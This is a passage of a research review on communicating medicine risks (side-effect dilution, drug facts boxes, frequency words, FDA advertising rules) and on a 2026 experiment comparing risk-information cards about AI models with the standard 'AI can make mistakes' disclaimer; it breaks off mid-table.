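In Study 1, 804 people listened to the soundtrack of a real commercial for Cymbalta, a depression drug. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the others heard a 75-second version that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as *less* severe.

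The same thing happened with a print advertisement, a one-page table of benefits and harms, the text of another advertisement and a description of an invented drug. The table below gives average severity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the five experiments in the main paper. The last column shows the difference in standard deviations.

| Study | What people heard or read | Major side effects only | Major and minor | Difference |
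|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cymbalta commercial (sound only) | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| 2a | Lunesta print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| 2b | Abilify table of benefits and harms | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| 2c | Concerta advertisement text | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Invented sleeping drug, Xylopinol | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

Across all six experiments, people who read only the major side effects gave higher severity ratings than people who read the full list, by an average of 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). This analysis included 2,855 people and excluded 204 who saw a specially formatted list in Study 3. The effect is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read only the major side effects would give the higher rating about 58% of the time.

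Sivanathan and Kakkar call this argument dilution, and they attribute it to people averaging the harms instead of adding them up. Suppose a reader would score each of Xylopinol's four major side effects (memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts) at 6 out of 7, and headache and dry mouth at 2 each. Adding the two minor effects to the list would raise the total from 24 to 28 but lower the average from 6 to about 4.7. The drug would therefore look worse to a reader who added the scores, and safer to one who averaged them.

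The real participants lowered their ratings by only a third of a point, so they can't have been taking a simple average. In this example, a fall of that size would mean that each minor side effect counted about a fifth as much as a major one. Even a small fall is in the wrong direction, because a drug that can cause liver damage does not become safer because it also causes dry mouth.

In several of the experiments, the longer list lowered ratings of the overall risk of using the drug as well as ratings of how serious its side effects were. In the Concerta experiment, people who had read the longer list even thought the drug safer to take (3.47 against 3.14 out of 7). The seriousness ratings alone might not show a mistake, because someone asked "how serious" a drug's side effects are could reasonably think of a typical one, which does become milder when dry mouth is added to the list. But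 that wouldn't explain the lower ratings of overall risk.

A more serious weakness concerns some people's belief that a drug with worse side effects must be more effective. When the researchers adjusted for this belief, the results of Studies 1 and 2a fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while those of Studies 2c and 3 remained significant.

The evidence that dilution makes drugs more attractive is also weaker than the evidence that it lowers perceived severity. In Studies 1, 2a and 3, the longer list had no significant direct effect on a drug's attractiveness, a score based on how likely people were to buy it, how effective they thought it was and what price they considered fair. The researchers instead found an indirect effect, in which the longer list lowered perceived severity and people who saw the side effects as less severe tended to find the drug more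 attractive. The first step comes from a randomised comparison, but the second is a correlation, so people may have judged the side effects less severe because they already found the drug attractive.

### Remembering more and worrying less

Accounts of dilution often leave out that people who heard the longer list of side effects remembered more of the major ones. After the Cymbalta commercial, Sivanathan and Kakkar asked everyone to recall the major side effects. Those who had heard the longer version correctly recalled 3.18 on average, against 2.78 for those who had heard the shorter one. The longer-version group still judged the major risks less severe, so inattention or forgetting doesn't explain why the longer list seemed less alarming.

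Among people who heard only the major side effects, those who recalled more of them rated the drug's risks as more severe, by about half a point for each additional effect recalled. Among people who heard the full list, recall was almost unrelated to severity ratings. People who recall more may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they listen, so this doesn't prove that the minor side effects caused the difference. But it suggests that a regulator who relied on a recall test alone could judge a long list too favorably.

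The recall result appears to contradict the FDA and RTI experiment, in which viewers remembered more from the shorter statement. The difference is probably related to how much the researchers cut. Betts and colleagues removed 9 of Abilify's 17 risks, which left viewers with much less to take in. Sivanathan and Kakkar removed only three seconds of sound, which would hardly reduce how much viewers had to remember.

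That still doesn't explain why the longer Cymbalta version did better. Perhaps hearing about dry mouth helped viewers tell, when asked, which of the other side effects counted as major. Whatever the reason, the result is poor evidence that long lists generally help people remember.

The two sets of experiments also differ on perceived severity. Sivanathan and Kakkar found that shorter lists raised it every time, whereas Betts and colleagues found that the statement's length affected it in only one of three groups. But the dilution effect in the Cymbalta commercial, the closest match to a television advertisement, was only 0.17 standard deviations. An experiment with 500 people in each illness group, half of them seeing each statement, would miss an effect of that size about half the time.

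If people average the severity of the risks they see, cutting a list will make a drug look more dangerous only when the deleted risks are milder than the ones that remain. Sivanathan and Kakkar met this condition by removing only minor side effects. A statement limited to serious and actionable risks might also omit fairly serious risks that patients can do nothing about, which could make the drug look safer.

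The experiments seem compatible. A large cut helps people remember the most important risks, and removing minor ones makes the rest look somewhat more severe. Neither team tested whether people could apply the information, for example by asking whether a man with liver disease should take the drug. Both kinds of cut can also omit a risk that matters to some patients, which average scores don't capture. For example, constipation may seem minor to most people who hear about Cymbalta, but not to someone who already has it from a strong painkiller.

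### Emphasis instead of deletion

Sivanathan and Kakkar also found a way to counter dilution without removing any side effects from the list. In Study 3, a third group read about all six of Xylopinol's side effects, with the four major ones in bold red 14-point type and the two minor ones in black 12-point type. This group's average severity rating was 5.84, compared with 5.85 for people who read only the major side effects and 5.52 for those who read the full list in plain type.

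Formatting therefore closed almost all of the gap. If people do average the side effects, the red type presumably led them to give the major ones more weight. The change is easy to make and keeps the information about headaches for readers who need it.

However, this is one experiment, with about 200 people in each group and an invented drug. The participants read only a short passage about side effects, with no slogan or picture of a smiling family to draw their attention away from the red type. Bold red type might also make any risk look worse, regardless of how people combine the risks in a list. The researchers could have checked this by showing another group only the four major side effects, in red. Ratings well above 5.85 from that group would have meant that the red itself was causing some of the alarm.

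Putting the major side effects first may not be enough. In a separate experiment with about 200 people, Sivanathan and Kakkar listed the minor side effects either before or after the major ones. The average severity ratings were 5.62 and 5.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit. A writer who keeps all the side effects in one list should probably separate the major ones visibly and not rely on order alone.

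Emphasising risk information on drug companies' websites has also improved recall a little. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* describes an experiment in which people with acid reflux saw a site with more or less prominent risk information. Greater prominence improved recall by 0.14 standard deviations, a barely statistically significant effect. People who saw the more prominent version were also somewhat more likely to recognise the drug's risk of fractures and the need for special liver tests.

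Emphasis is harder on television because a narrator can't use color to make spoken risks stand out. An advertisement could show the major risks on screen while the narrator reads them, or the narrator could pause after them or announce that the next three risks are the dangerous ones. None of the experiments described here compared these methods with cutting the list.

### Seeing the same advertisement four times

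In most experiments, people see an advertisement once, but viewers at home may see it several times in an evening. If people learned the whole list of risks from repeated viewing, there would be less need to shorten it.

Betts, Aikin and colleagues (2019), in *Taking repeated exposure into account*, tested this with 616 adults who had seasonal allergies, and analysed the answers of 601. Participants watched an hour of television, two episodes of a gardening programme with six commercial breaks, at research facilities in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Bethesda, Maryland. A realistic advertisement for an invented allergy drug, Trinase, appeared once, twice or four times. Everyone saw it at the end of the last break, so the time since the last viewing was the same for each group.

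Compared with people who saw the advertisement once, those who saw it four times had 2.36 times the odds of recalling more risks. They were also better at telling real risks from made-up ones. Out of seven claims, where guessing would average 3.5 correct answers, people judged an average of 4.30 correctly after one viewing, 4.61 after two and 4.91 after four.

But across all the groups, participants still recalled an average of only 1.09 of the advertisement's seven risks, and 36% recalled none, although 99% recognised the name Trinase. Recall of benefits improved between one viewing and two and then levelled off, while recall of risks was still improving at four.

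Seeing the advertisement more often did not significantly change how likely or serious people thought the risks were. It also did not change whether they intended to look up information about Trinase, ask a doctor about it or take it. As with the Cymbalta commercial, people could remember more without changing their opinion of the drug.

Participants' average ratings of their own attention fell from 3.58 after one viewing to 3.24 after two and 2.77 after four. Their memory kept improving, even though the drop in attention looks like the start of habituation. Betts and colleagues suggest that the attention question may partly have measured irritation. People who report paying less attention to a repeated warning may still be learning from it, at least over a single hour.

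Seeing an advertisement four times in an hour is also very different from seeing a notice under every conversation with an assistant for months. Repeating the advertisement gives people another chance to learn its seven risks, but someone who has already read "AI can make mistakes" learns little from reading it again.

### Hiding risks behind a web address

Every argument for a short list assumes that whoever shortens it wants people to understand the risks. But drug companies advertise to sell drugs, and US spending on drug advertisements aimed at the public exceeded $10 billion in 2024, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. A company allowed to move risks to a website has an incentive to move the ones that put buyers off.

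Companies can do this while following the rules. *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements* found that most banner advertisements directed people to fuller information. But the main part of the advertisement did not give risks a fair share of space relative to benefits. The risks typically sat in a small box that readers had to scroll by hand or that scrolled by itself too quickly to read comfortably. A person who glanced at the banner would see the benefits and perhaps none of the risks.

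A company can also include a risk in the first layer but make it easy to miss. Betts and colleagues cite an analysis of television advertisements in which narrators read the risks faster than the benefits, in long sentences and often over images unrelated to risk. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes companies listing harms in small type, in lists so long that readers can't tell how common or important each harm is. Requiring advertisements to include every risk would prevent companies from leaving any out, but it would make individual risks easier to obscure.

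One answer would be to let companies use a short list of risks but not choose the risks themselves. FDA already approves the wording of Medication Guides, so it could in principle also specify which risks belong in a drug's major statement. Both teams' evidence would support this approach better than a complete list or one the advertiser chooses.

### The plan to end adequate provision

FDA favors the complete list of risks. In September 2025 it announced that it would close what it called the adequate provision "loophole". *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the US government's July 2026 agenda of planned regulations included a proposal to make broadcast advertisements carry the full brief summary, with a target date of December 2026. The agency argues that companies have misused adequate provision to conceal critical safety risks, leading to inappropriate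 use of drugs and damaging public trust.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, argued more forcefully that "only radical transparency" will break a cycle of overmedicalisation, according to pharmaphorum's *What does FDA's proposed DTC advertising rule mean for pharma?* Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reports that the administration maintains the change "does not constitute a ban".

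Many critics think the plan would amount to a ban. The lawyers Levy and Wasserstein (2026) argue in *Coming Soon* that the full summary could make television advertisements too long for companies to afford. Zywicki makes the same argument and quotes FDA's expectation of "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". He also thinks any surviving commercials would contain too much medical jargon to be useful. Kennedy had previously called for an outright ban, so some supporters of the plan may not see fewer advertisements as a drawback.

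Others doubt that the concealment happens on television. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, reports that 98% of 212 FDA warning letters about drug promotion concerned digital channels, mostly the websites of particular drugs. The figure comes from VAB, a television advertising group with an interest in the answer. If the figure is right, some viewers who follow a commercial's web address may reach a site that FDA considers misleading, and lengthening the commercial would not correct that site.

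Critics on the opposite side include the consumer group Public Citizen, which petitioned FDA in July 2026 to ban drug advertising to the public, arguing that neither new rules nor stricter enforcement could adequately deal with its harms.

The plan is also somewhat inconsistent with FDA's other work on risk information. Axios points out that in 2015 guidance on print advertisements, the agency preferred a summary of the most important risks to an exhaustive list. In 2017, the agency considered shortening the major statement. Its proposed leaflet would cut a Medication Guide to one page. FDA's experiment with RTI suggests that viewers would remember fewer of the important risks from a longer list, and Sivanathan and Kakkar's results suggest that they might also take those risks less seriously.

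But neither team tested anything as long as a full brief summary. The longest statement in the FDA and RTI experiment contained 17 risks. Listing side effects for several minutes might dilute the serious ones even further or put people off the drug entirely. Before making the rule final, FDA could run an experiment comparing the full summary with the current major statement, a shorter list and a complete list that emphasises the major risks.

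FDA does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026. On 11 November, Zywicki described it as "still in the early stages". According to Eglovitch, agencies often miss the dates in the government's agenda, sometimes by years.

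## The drug facts box: giving numbers and saying what is not known

The dispute over television advertisements is mostly about how many harms to list. Patients also need to know how often those harms happen and how much the drug helps. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report in *The Drug Facts Box* that only 13% of the drug advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any figures on benefit.

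Even accurate figures can mislead. Lipitor's maker advertised that the drug cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, so about 13 of every 1,000 people who took Lipitor for four years would avoid a stroke because of it. Patients can't find figures like these in Medication Guides, which cover what a drug is for but not how well it works.

The two researchers, both doctors at Dartmouth, designed the drug facts box to supply what was missing. It is a one-page summary of what happened to people who took a drug in a trial and to similar people who didn't. It differs from the similarly named Drug Facts panel on nonprescription medicines, which has no trial results. The figures come mainly from FDA reviews, which are public but typically run to hundreds of pages. According to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*,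 the boxes the researchers tested also gave the year FDA approved the drug, so readers could see how long it had been in use.

### Abilify on one page

The Abilify television advertisement in the FDA and RTI experiment listed 17 risks. Abilify is an antipsychotic that doctors can add when an antidepressant has not worked well enough. FDA approved this use after two identical six-week trials in which patients already taking an antidepressant added either Abilify or a placebo. Schwartz and Woloshin combined the results in a drug facts box, whose main figures are in the table below.

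| After six weeks | Difference with Abilify |
|---|---|
| Depression score, on a 60-point scale | Improved by 3 points more |
| Much better (score at least halved, no longer major depression) | 11 more people in 100 |
| Severe restlessness, called akathisia | 21 more people in 100 (25 against 4) |
| Substantial weight gain | 4 more people in 100 |

Suppose 100 patients add Abilify to their antidepressant. About 11 of them will get much better because of it, and about 21 will become severely restless because of it. Someone worn down by depression might accept those odds, and someone who is more or less coping might not. Neither could work them out from Abilify's magazine advertisement, which gave no benefit figures and put akathisia in a list with headache and nausea. (Mixing serious and minor effects can also make the serious ones seem milder, as the dilution experiments found.)

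A box can also show that a drug may not work. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, includes one for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The drug's two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. The box puts that result beside figures for brain swelling and bleeding. A list of side effects alone, however clear, would not tell a family that the drug may not help.

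### Choosing the better heartburn drug

FDA first worried that ordinary people would not understand the numbers. In an early study of 203 people, 97% correctly read percentages from the benefit part of a box. Another 274 people saw a harder box, with nine rows of figures on the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, and answered about four in five questions correctly.

Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch then ran two national randomised trials, published in 2009. Wiencke describes the first in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. People saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with invented names and real data. One drug clearly worked better. The researchers gave 109 people a drug facts box for each drug and the other 122 the usual small-print summary.

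Of the people who had the boxes, 68% chose the objectively better drug, compared with 31% of those who had the usual summary. The gap in understanding was wider, with 70% of the first group and 8% of the second recognising that the better drug was "a lot more effective".

The second trial concerned two drugs that prevent heart attacks and included 219 adults, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. Of the people given boxes, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs, a statin, reduced the risk. Of those without boxes, only 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

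Choosing between two drugs tests whether readers can apply what they have read, and FDA's one-page handouts did not improve that ability. The drug facts boxes probably succeeded because they added facts that readers needed to choose, whereas the handouts mostly rearranged or shortened facts that readers already had.

The comparison groups got no benefit figures, so the trials show the value of supplying numbers, but not that a table works better than a paragraph containing the same numbers. The prescription choices were hypothetical, and nearly a third of the people given drug facts boxes still did not choose the better heartburn drug. Schwartz and Woloshin disclose that they founded and own shares in a company called Informulary.

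There is less independent evidence. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that only two small randomised trials of fact boxes were eligible for a German guideline on health information. Both trials had favourable results, but the guideline made no clear recommendation.

A column of placebo figures can also confuse people who might be expected to understand it. *Understanding adverse drug reactions in package leaflets* describes a test with 27 health science students, who saw that 18.4% of women on a contraceptive pill had headaches, as did 20.5% of women on a placebo. The researchers asked in how many of 100 women the pill would cause a headache. The figures suggest that the answer is none, but no student gave that answer. Twelve repeated the figure for women on the pill. Some of Schwartz and Woloshin's boxes state the difference, with phrases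 such as "23% more had no relapses", so readers may not have to subtract.

FDA's advisory committee on risk communication unanimously endorsed the drug facts box, and in 2010 Congress told FDA to consider it. FDA replied that it needed another three to five years to study the evidence. The agency's 2023 proposal for a one-page leaflet has no heading for how well the drug works.

### Two kinds of unknown

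Trial figures cover only the outcomes researchers measured, in the people they studied, for as long as the trial lasted. In *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, Schwartz and Woloshin write that the typical trial behind a new drug has about 450 patients and lasts about 14 weeks. If a drug harms one user in 5,000, a trial in which 450 people take it has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding even one case.

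A drug's benefit can be uncertain too. The FDA approves almost half of new drugs based on a surrogate outcome, an indirect measure such as cholesterol level or tumour size on a scan. Improving that measure does not always help patients live longer or healthier lives.

The multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri had both problems. FDA approved it one year into trials planned to last two. The two doctors' drug facts box shows that 76% of patients on Tysabri had no relapses in the first year, compared with 53% on placebo, but it lists the change in disability as "Unknown". The drug was soon taken off the market after two patients developed PML, a brain infection that is often fatal. It returned once researchers had identified risk factors, but new cases then appeared among patients thought to be at low risk. Nobody could have listed PML on the first label, so FDA could only have warned people that the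 drug was new and that the trials might have missed something.

In a 2011 online trial with 2,944 US adults, the two doctors tested whether such a warning would change people's minds. Many participants already had too much faith in FDA approval. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

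Each person chose between two free cholesterol drugs with the same side effects, one that had reduced heart attacks and one that had only lowered cholesterol. Each person also chose between two heartburn drugs that differed only in when FDA had approved them, one that year and the other eight years earlier.

For each pair, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no explanation, a short explanation, or the explanation plus advice. For the weaker cholesterol drug, the explanation was that it had only been shown to lower cholesterol and "It is not known whether it will help patients feel better or live longer." For the new heartburn drug, it was that rare but serious side effects of any new drug may emerge after more people have used it. The advice was to ask for a cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks, or a heartburn drug with a longer track record. The table shows the percentage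 of each group that gave each answer, including answers to two follow-up questions reported in Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*.

| Answer | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | 59 | 71 | 71 |
| Would ask for it even if the doctor recommended the other | 49 | 58 | 61 |
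| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34 | 53 | 53 |
| Thought the older heartburn drug was safer | 31 | 45 | 46 |

An explanation of a sentence or two changed the choice of about one person in eight for the cholesterol drugs and one in five for the heartburn drugs. Without it, two-thirds of people picked the newer heartburn drug, apparently because they assumed newer drugs were better, and 47% of those given the explanation picked it too.

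Adding advice made no difference to either choice. The right response was already obvious because the alternative was on the same screen, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that frightening messages work better when they tell people how to respond. A plain explanation also leaves the decision to the reader, who may have good reasons to prefer the newer drug.

In the medicine-label research, this is the closest test of warning people about a fault that nobody has found yet, as AI developers also must. The explanation worked even though it named no particular side effect. However, participants read it while choosing and had an equally good alternative with a longer record, whereas someone who reads "AI can make mistakes" under a single answer has no other answer to switch to.

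### Doubts that readers barely registered

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,727 German adults to read one of eight summaries about Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus (ringing in the ears). Participants imagined that they had tinnitus and that several treatments had failed.

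The most confident summary used the wording "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus", while the others used "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus". Some added that the pros and cons "cannot be fully judged" and gave one, two or three of these reasons: few people had taken part, all participants had been exposed to loud noise at work, and the company had not published all its studies.

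Changing "show" to "indicate" had no detectable effect on how effective people thought the drug was. The type of reason had no detectable effect either, although the researchers had expected the unpublished studies to lower people's ratings the most. The number of reasons mattered slightly. Of the people who read three reasons, 47.2% thought Oroxil might possibly help, compared with 56.3% of those who read two. But the results for three reasons did not differ significantly from those for one, so this is weak evidence that each added reason makes people more doubtful. The researchers found no meaningful differences in people's confidence in their judgement or in whether they would take the drug.

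Some readers may have understood the text despite the null result, because "Oroxil may possibly help" was one of only five possible answers and is a fair reading of nearly all the versions. Still, a reader who learns that a company has held back some of its studies should probably become more doubtful, and few did.

Two differences between the trials may explain the results. The American participants read what the missing evidence meant for them: the drug might not help them live longer, or might turn out to have a serious side effect. The German participants read about faults in the research and had to work out for themselves why a small study matters. The Americans also had a better-tested alternative, whereas the Germans were imagining a condition that nothing else had relieved. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so this is still a guess.

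Saying only that a risk is "unknown" can make readers distrust the drug company. Tong, Raynor and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side-effects information*, showed redesigned leaflets to 18 people in three focus groups in Sydney. The leaflets said "likelihood unknown" where the researchers had no figure for a side effect. Participants strongly disliked the phrase. They thought it meant that the company had not tested the drug properly or wanted protection from lawsuits, and one took it to mean that "the likelihood is infinity". The study was too small to show how common such reactions are, but European leaflets use a similar label, "not known", for side effects whose frequency can't be estimated.

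Calling an effect "unknown" also doesn't tell readers whether there is reason to suspect harm. Drugs similar to Belviq, a weight-loss drug, had left the market because they damaged hearts, and FDA had ordered a long trial to check Belviq for the same problem. Belviq's label stated that its effect on heart disease and death had not been established, which could suggest that the drug might even protect the heart. Schwartz and Woloshin argue that labels should give the reason for such a trial and the date when its results are due.

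### What readers think "common" means

Many leaflets describe how often side effects happen in words. Since 1998, European guidelines have given each word a range.

| Word | Official meaning | People affected in every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 1,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
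| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 |

Readers don't know these definitions, and they interpret the words very differently. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (Berry, Raynor and Knapp, 2002) reports four studies that tested the words with more than 750 people, who greatly overestimated the risks.

In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* (2004), the same researchers, Knapp, Raynor and Berry, then tested the words on 120 patients taking statins, recruited at heart clinics in Leeds. Those who read that constipation was "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, while those who read that it affected 2.5% of users put it at 8.1%. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, the average estimates were 18% among those who read "rare" and 2.1% among those who read the true figure, 0.04%.

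Of 10,000 people who take the statin, about 250 would get constipation and 4 would get pancreatitis. Patients who read the risks described only in words would expect 3,420 and 1,800. A patient who gives up the statin for fear of pancreatitis may therefore be avoiding a risk 450 times smaller than they think.

Even the patients who saw the numbers guessed too high on average, but each group had about 30 people, so a few very high guesses could raise the average a lot. If 28 people correctly answered 0.04% and two answered 30%, the average would be about 2%.

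Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten trials and found the same pattern. Estimates for "common" side effects were about 35 percentage points higher with words than with numbers, and estimates for "rare" ones were about 10 points higher. The evidence is consistent, but two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, mostly with people imagining an illness.

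Choosing better words doesn't seem to help. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, surveyed 1,003 adults in England and found that 81.2% thought a "common" mild side effect would affect more than one person in ten. "Likely", "high chance" and even "fair chance" produced similar estimates. "Uncommon", "rare" and "unlikely" were also hard to tell apart, with most people's answers for mild effects falling between 11 and 1,000 in 10,000. People apparently sorted every phrase into "likely" or "not likely" instead of the five official grades. An AI assistant uses the same kind of words when it writes "rarely" or "probably".

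Unusually, people with degrees were more likely to overestimate the risk meant by "common" than people with no academic qualifications, and people who seldom needed help with leaflets were also more likely to overestimate it. But education and other personal characteristics explained little of the variation, so tailoring the words to particular groups would probably not fix the problem.

### Putting the number beside the word

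European guidelines now recommend combining a word with a number, as in "common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". This may help only partly. *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies in which people expected fewer or milder side effects when they saw the combination than when they saw the word alone. But in a 339-person trial described by Yang and colleagues, the combination led to higher estimates than numbers alone for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel that was tested, and four of those differences were statistically significant. Knapp, who led the trial, cautions in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that it was a single online study of one medicine.

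In *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets* (2017), a companion report from the English survey, Webster and colleagues asked people how likely they thought they were to get a side effect themselves. When an effect was described as "common", with "up to 1 in 10" printed beside it, 45% still thought it was likely or very likely to happen to them. People seem to give the number much less weight once they have read the word, so a writer who has a figure should probably leave the word out.

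Researchers disagree about which kind of number to use. Cancer Research UK's *Confusing leaflets put patients off medication* (2009) reports that 285 visitors to its website understood "one in five people" better than "20 per cent". Another randomised trial by Schwartz and Woloshin, with 2,944 people, found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. Percentages and frequencies are both much better than the word "common".

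Many of Tong and colleagues' participants preferred not to be given numbers, and some had trouble understanding likelihood. One group agreed that likelihood meant how soon a side effect would start, for example within 12 hours for a dry cough and 48 hours for yellow skin.

### When the leaflet frightens people

Misreading a risk can lead to harm. In 1995, British news reports and warning letters to doctors said that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 0.014%, or about one woman in 7,000. Büchter and colleagues recount that many women stopped taking the pills, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

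Leaflets can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Herber and colleagues' German focus groups described fear more often than any other reaction, and one participant said that seeing all the side effects made him feel "already ill". The researchers also cite a German survey in which a quarter of participants had stopped taking a medicine after reading about its side effects. In Australia, over two-thirds of family doctors reported having patients who refused a medicine because of a badly designed leaflet. The Australian figure counts doctors with such patients, so it does not show how many patients refuse.

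Expecting a side effect can also help cause one, which researchers call the nocebo effect. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everyone took a placebo. Of the people who read a standard description of side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms it could not have caused, compared with 39.2% of those who read a description with positive wording, which emphasises the people who stay well. Writers can use such wording honestly if they give both numbers, for example that 10 people in 100 get headaches and 90 don't.

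Giving numbers seems to reduce fear without hiding anything. In the pooled trials, people who saw numbers were more willing to take the medicine than people who saw words, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for "common" side effects and by 1.45 for "very common" ones. The trials measured only what people said they intended to do and did not track whether they took the medicine. Vague words about benefits can mislead in the other direction. Susan Blalock, a researcher at the UNC Eshelman School of Pharmacy, found that describing side effects without numbers made people less willing to take a medicine, while describing benefits without numbers made them more willing.

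Some patients who stop a medicine after reading the leaflet may be making a sensible choice. A person who stopped Abilify on learning that 25 in 100 users became severely restless would be acting reasonably. But the patients in Herber and colleagues' groups who stopped their tablets often did so because the many possible side effects seemed to outweigh the benefits. European leaflets rarely give figures for benefits, so these patients had almost no information to weigh against a long list of harms.

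## The notice that AI can make mistakes, tested against fuller risk information

The standing disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" mentions no specific harms, whereas a medicine leaflet may list too many. In an experiment with 500 US adults, reported in November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller information would have more effect than the disclaimer. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

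The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the standing disclaimer at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other four groups, 384 people in all, read a series of cards about the risks of language models before the chat.

### Cards about what can go wrong

Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, illustrated it with a short health conversation and pointed out what was wrong with the assistant's reply. In one conversation, someone says they and their partner are thinking about starting a family and asks how to prepare. The assistant's advice is for "you and your husband", although the person never mentioned being a woman or having a husband.

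After a five-second delay, participants had to rate how important the card's information was and say whether they already knew it. They also wrote a short reflection after each set of cards.

Two groups read cards about general risks, from a published list of the ethical and social risks of language models. The other two read cards about health risks, from a list drawn up for public health. Beforehand, one group from each pair also read cards on how the models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that it is often hard to trace a claim to its source. Many participants had probably never seen such an explanation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about language models in health, and found that they rarely explained how the models produce text.

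All five groups then went through the same five conversations, based on real posts from online health communities. The topics were a blood test that suggested pre-diabetes, months of low mood, loneliness after a move to a new city, arthritic knees, and trouble eating well in the evenings. Participants clicked "Send" and watched the answer appear as if someone were typing it. GPT-5.2 had written the answers in January 2026, and the researchers used them unedited.

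### Less trust, but no more confidence

Participants then rated their trust in AI assistants for health information, using 11 statements and a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen only the standing disclaimer averaged 3.13, and those who had read cards averaged 2.73. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66), which means a typical card reader would be less trusting than about 67% of the disclaimer group.

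The health cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general cards did. Explaining how the models work lowered it by 0.21, which fell just short of statistical significance in the main test and just reached it in a backup test. The two estimates are too close to show that health-specific wording matters more than explaining the mechanism. The general and health cards also described different risks, so the wording may not be why the health cards lowered trust more.

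Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use an assistant for health information. Average confidence was 3.85 among card readers and 3.97 in the disclaimer group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of 0.07 standard deviations, so the cards almost certainly did not raise average confidence much.

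Participants' written comments suggest why. Many already knew that assistants make mistakes but had not pictured what those mistakes look like. One wrote, "I did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts." Participants most often concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. Some dismissed the examples as worse than anything their own assistant produced, and one suggested that paying $20 a month for ChatGPT explained the difference. Others learned the wrong lesson, including one who took an example about privacy to mean that the assistant could retrieve a real person's medical records.

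### Who changed their minds, and about what

Before the cards, participants answered two quiz questions, one about what a language model does and one about how to treat the information it gives. In the disclaimer group, people who did worse on the quiz trusted assistants more and felt more sure about when to use them.

The cards' effects depended strongly on the quiz score. These rough estimates, in points on the five-point scales, combine the average differences with the coefficients that Zhou and colleagues report.

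| Quiz questions right | Effect of cards on trust | Effect of cards on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| One | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Both | −0.1 | +0.3 |

People who got both questions right hardly changed in trust but became somewhat more confident. People who got neither right lost a good deal of trust and probably some confidence. The estimates assume that each correct answer makes the same difference, which two questions can't really test.

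The quiz itself may also partly explain the trust result. The right answer to the second question is that users should cross-check a model's output. People who got it right were already cautious, so they had less trust to lose.

People who disliked analytical thinking also became less confident after reading the cards. For someone one standard deviation below average on the scale, the estimated drop is about a third of a point. But these comparisons were exploratory. The paper's methods section describes 15 and its results section mentions ten, of which three were statistically significant. Only the link between quiz score and confidence would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

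For each kind of task, participants also rated how comfortable they would be using an assistant and using an ordinary search engine. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, the cards shifted people away from the assistant and towards search.

| Task | Shift towards search | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a condition or impairment | 0.30 | Unlikely |
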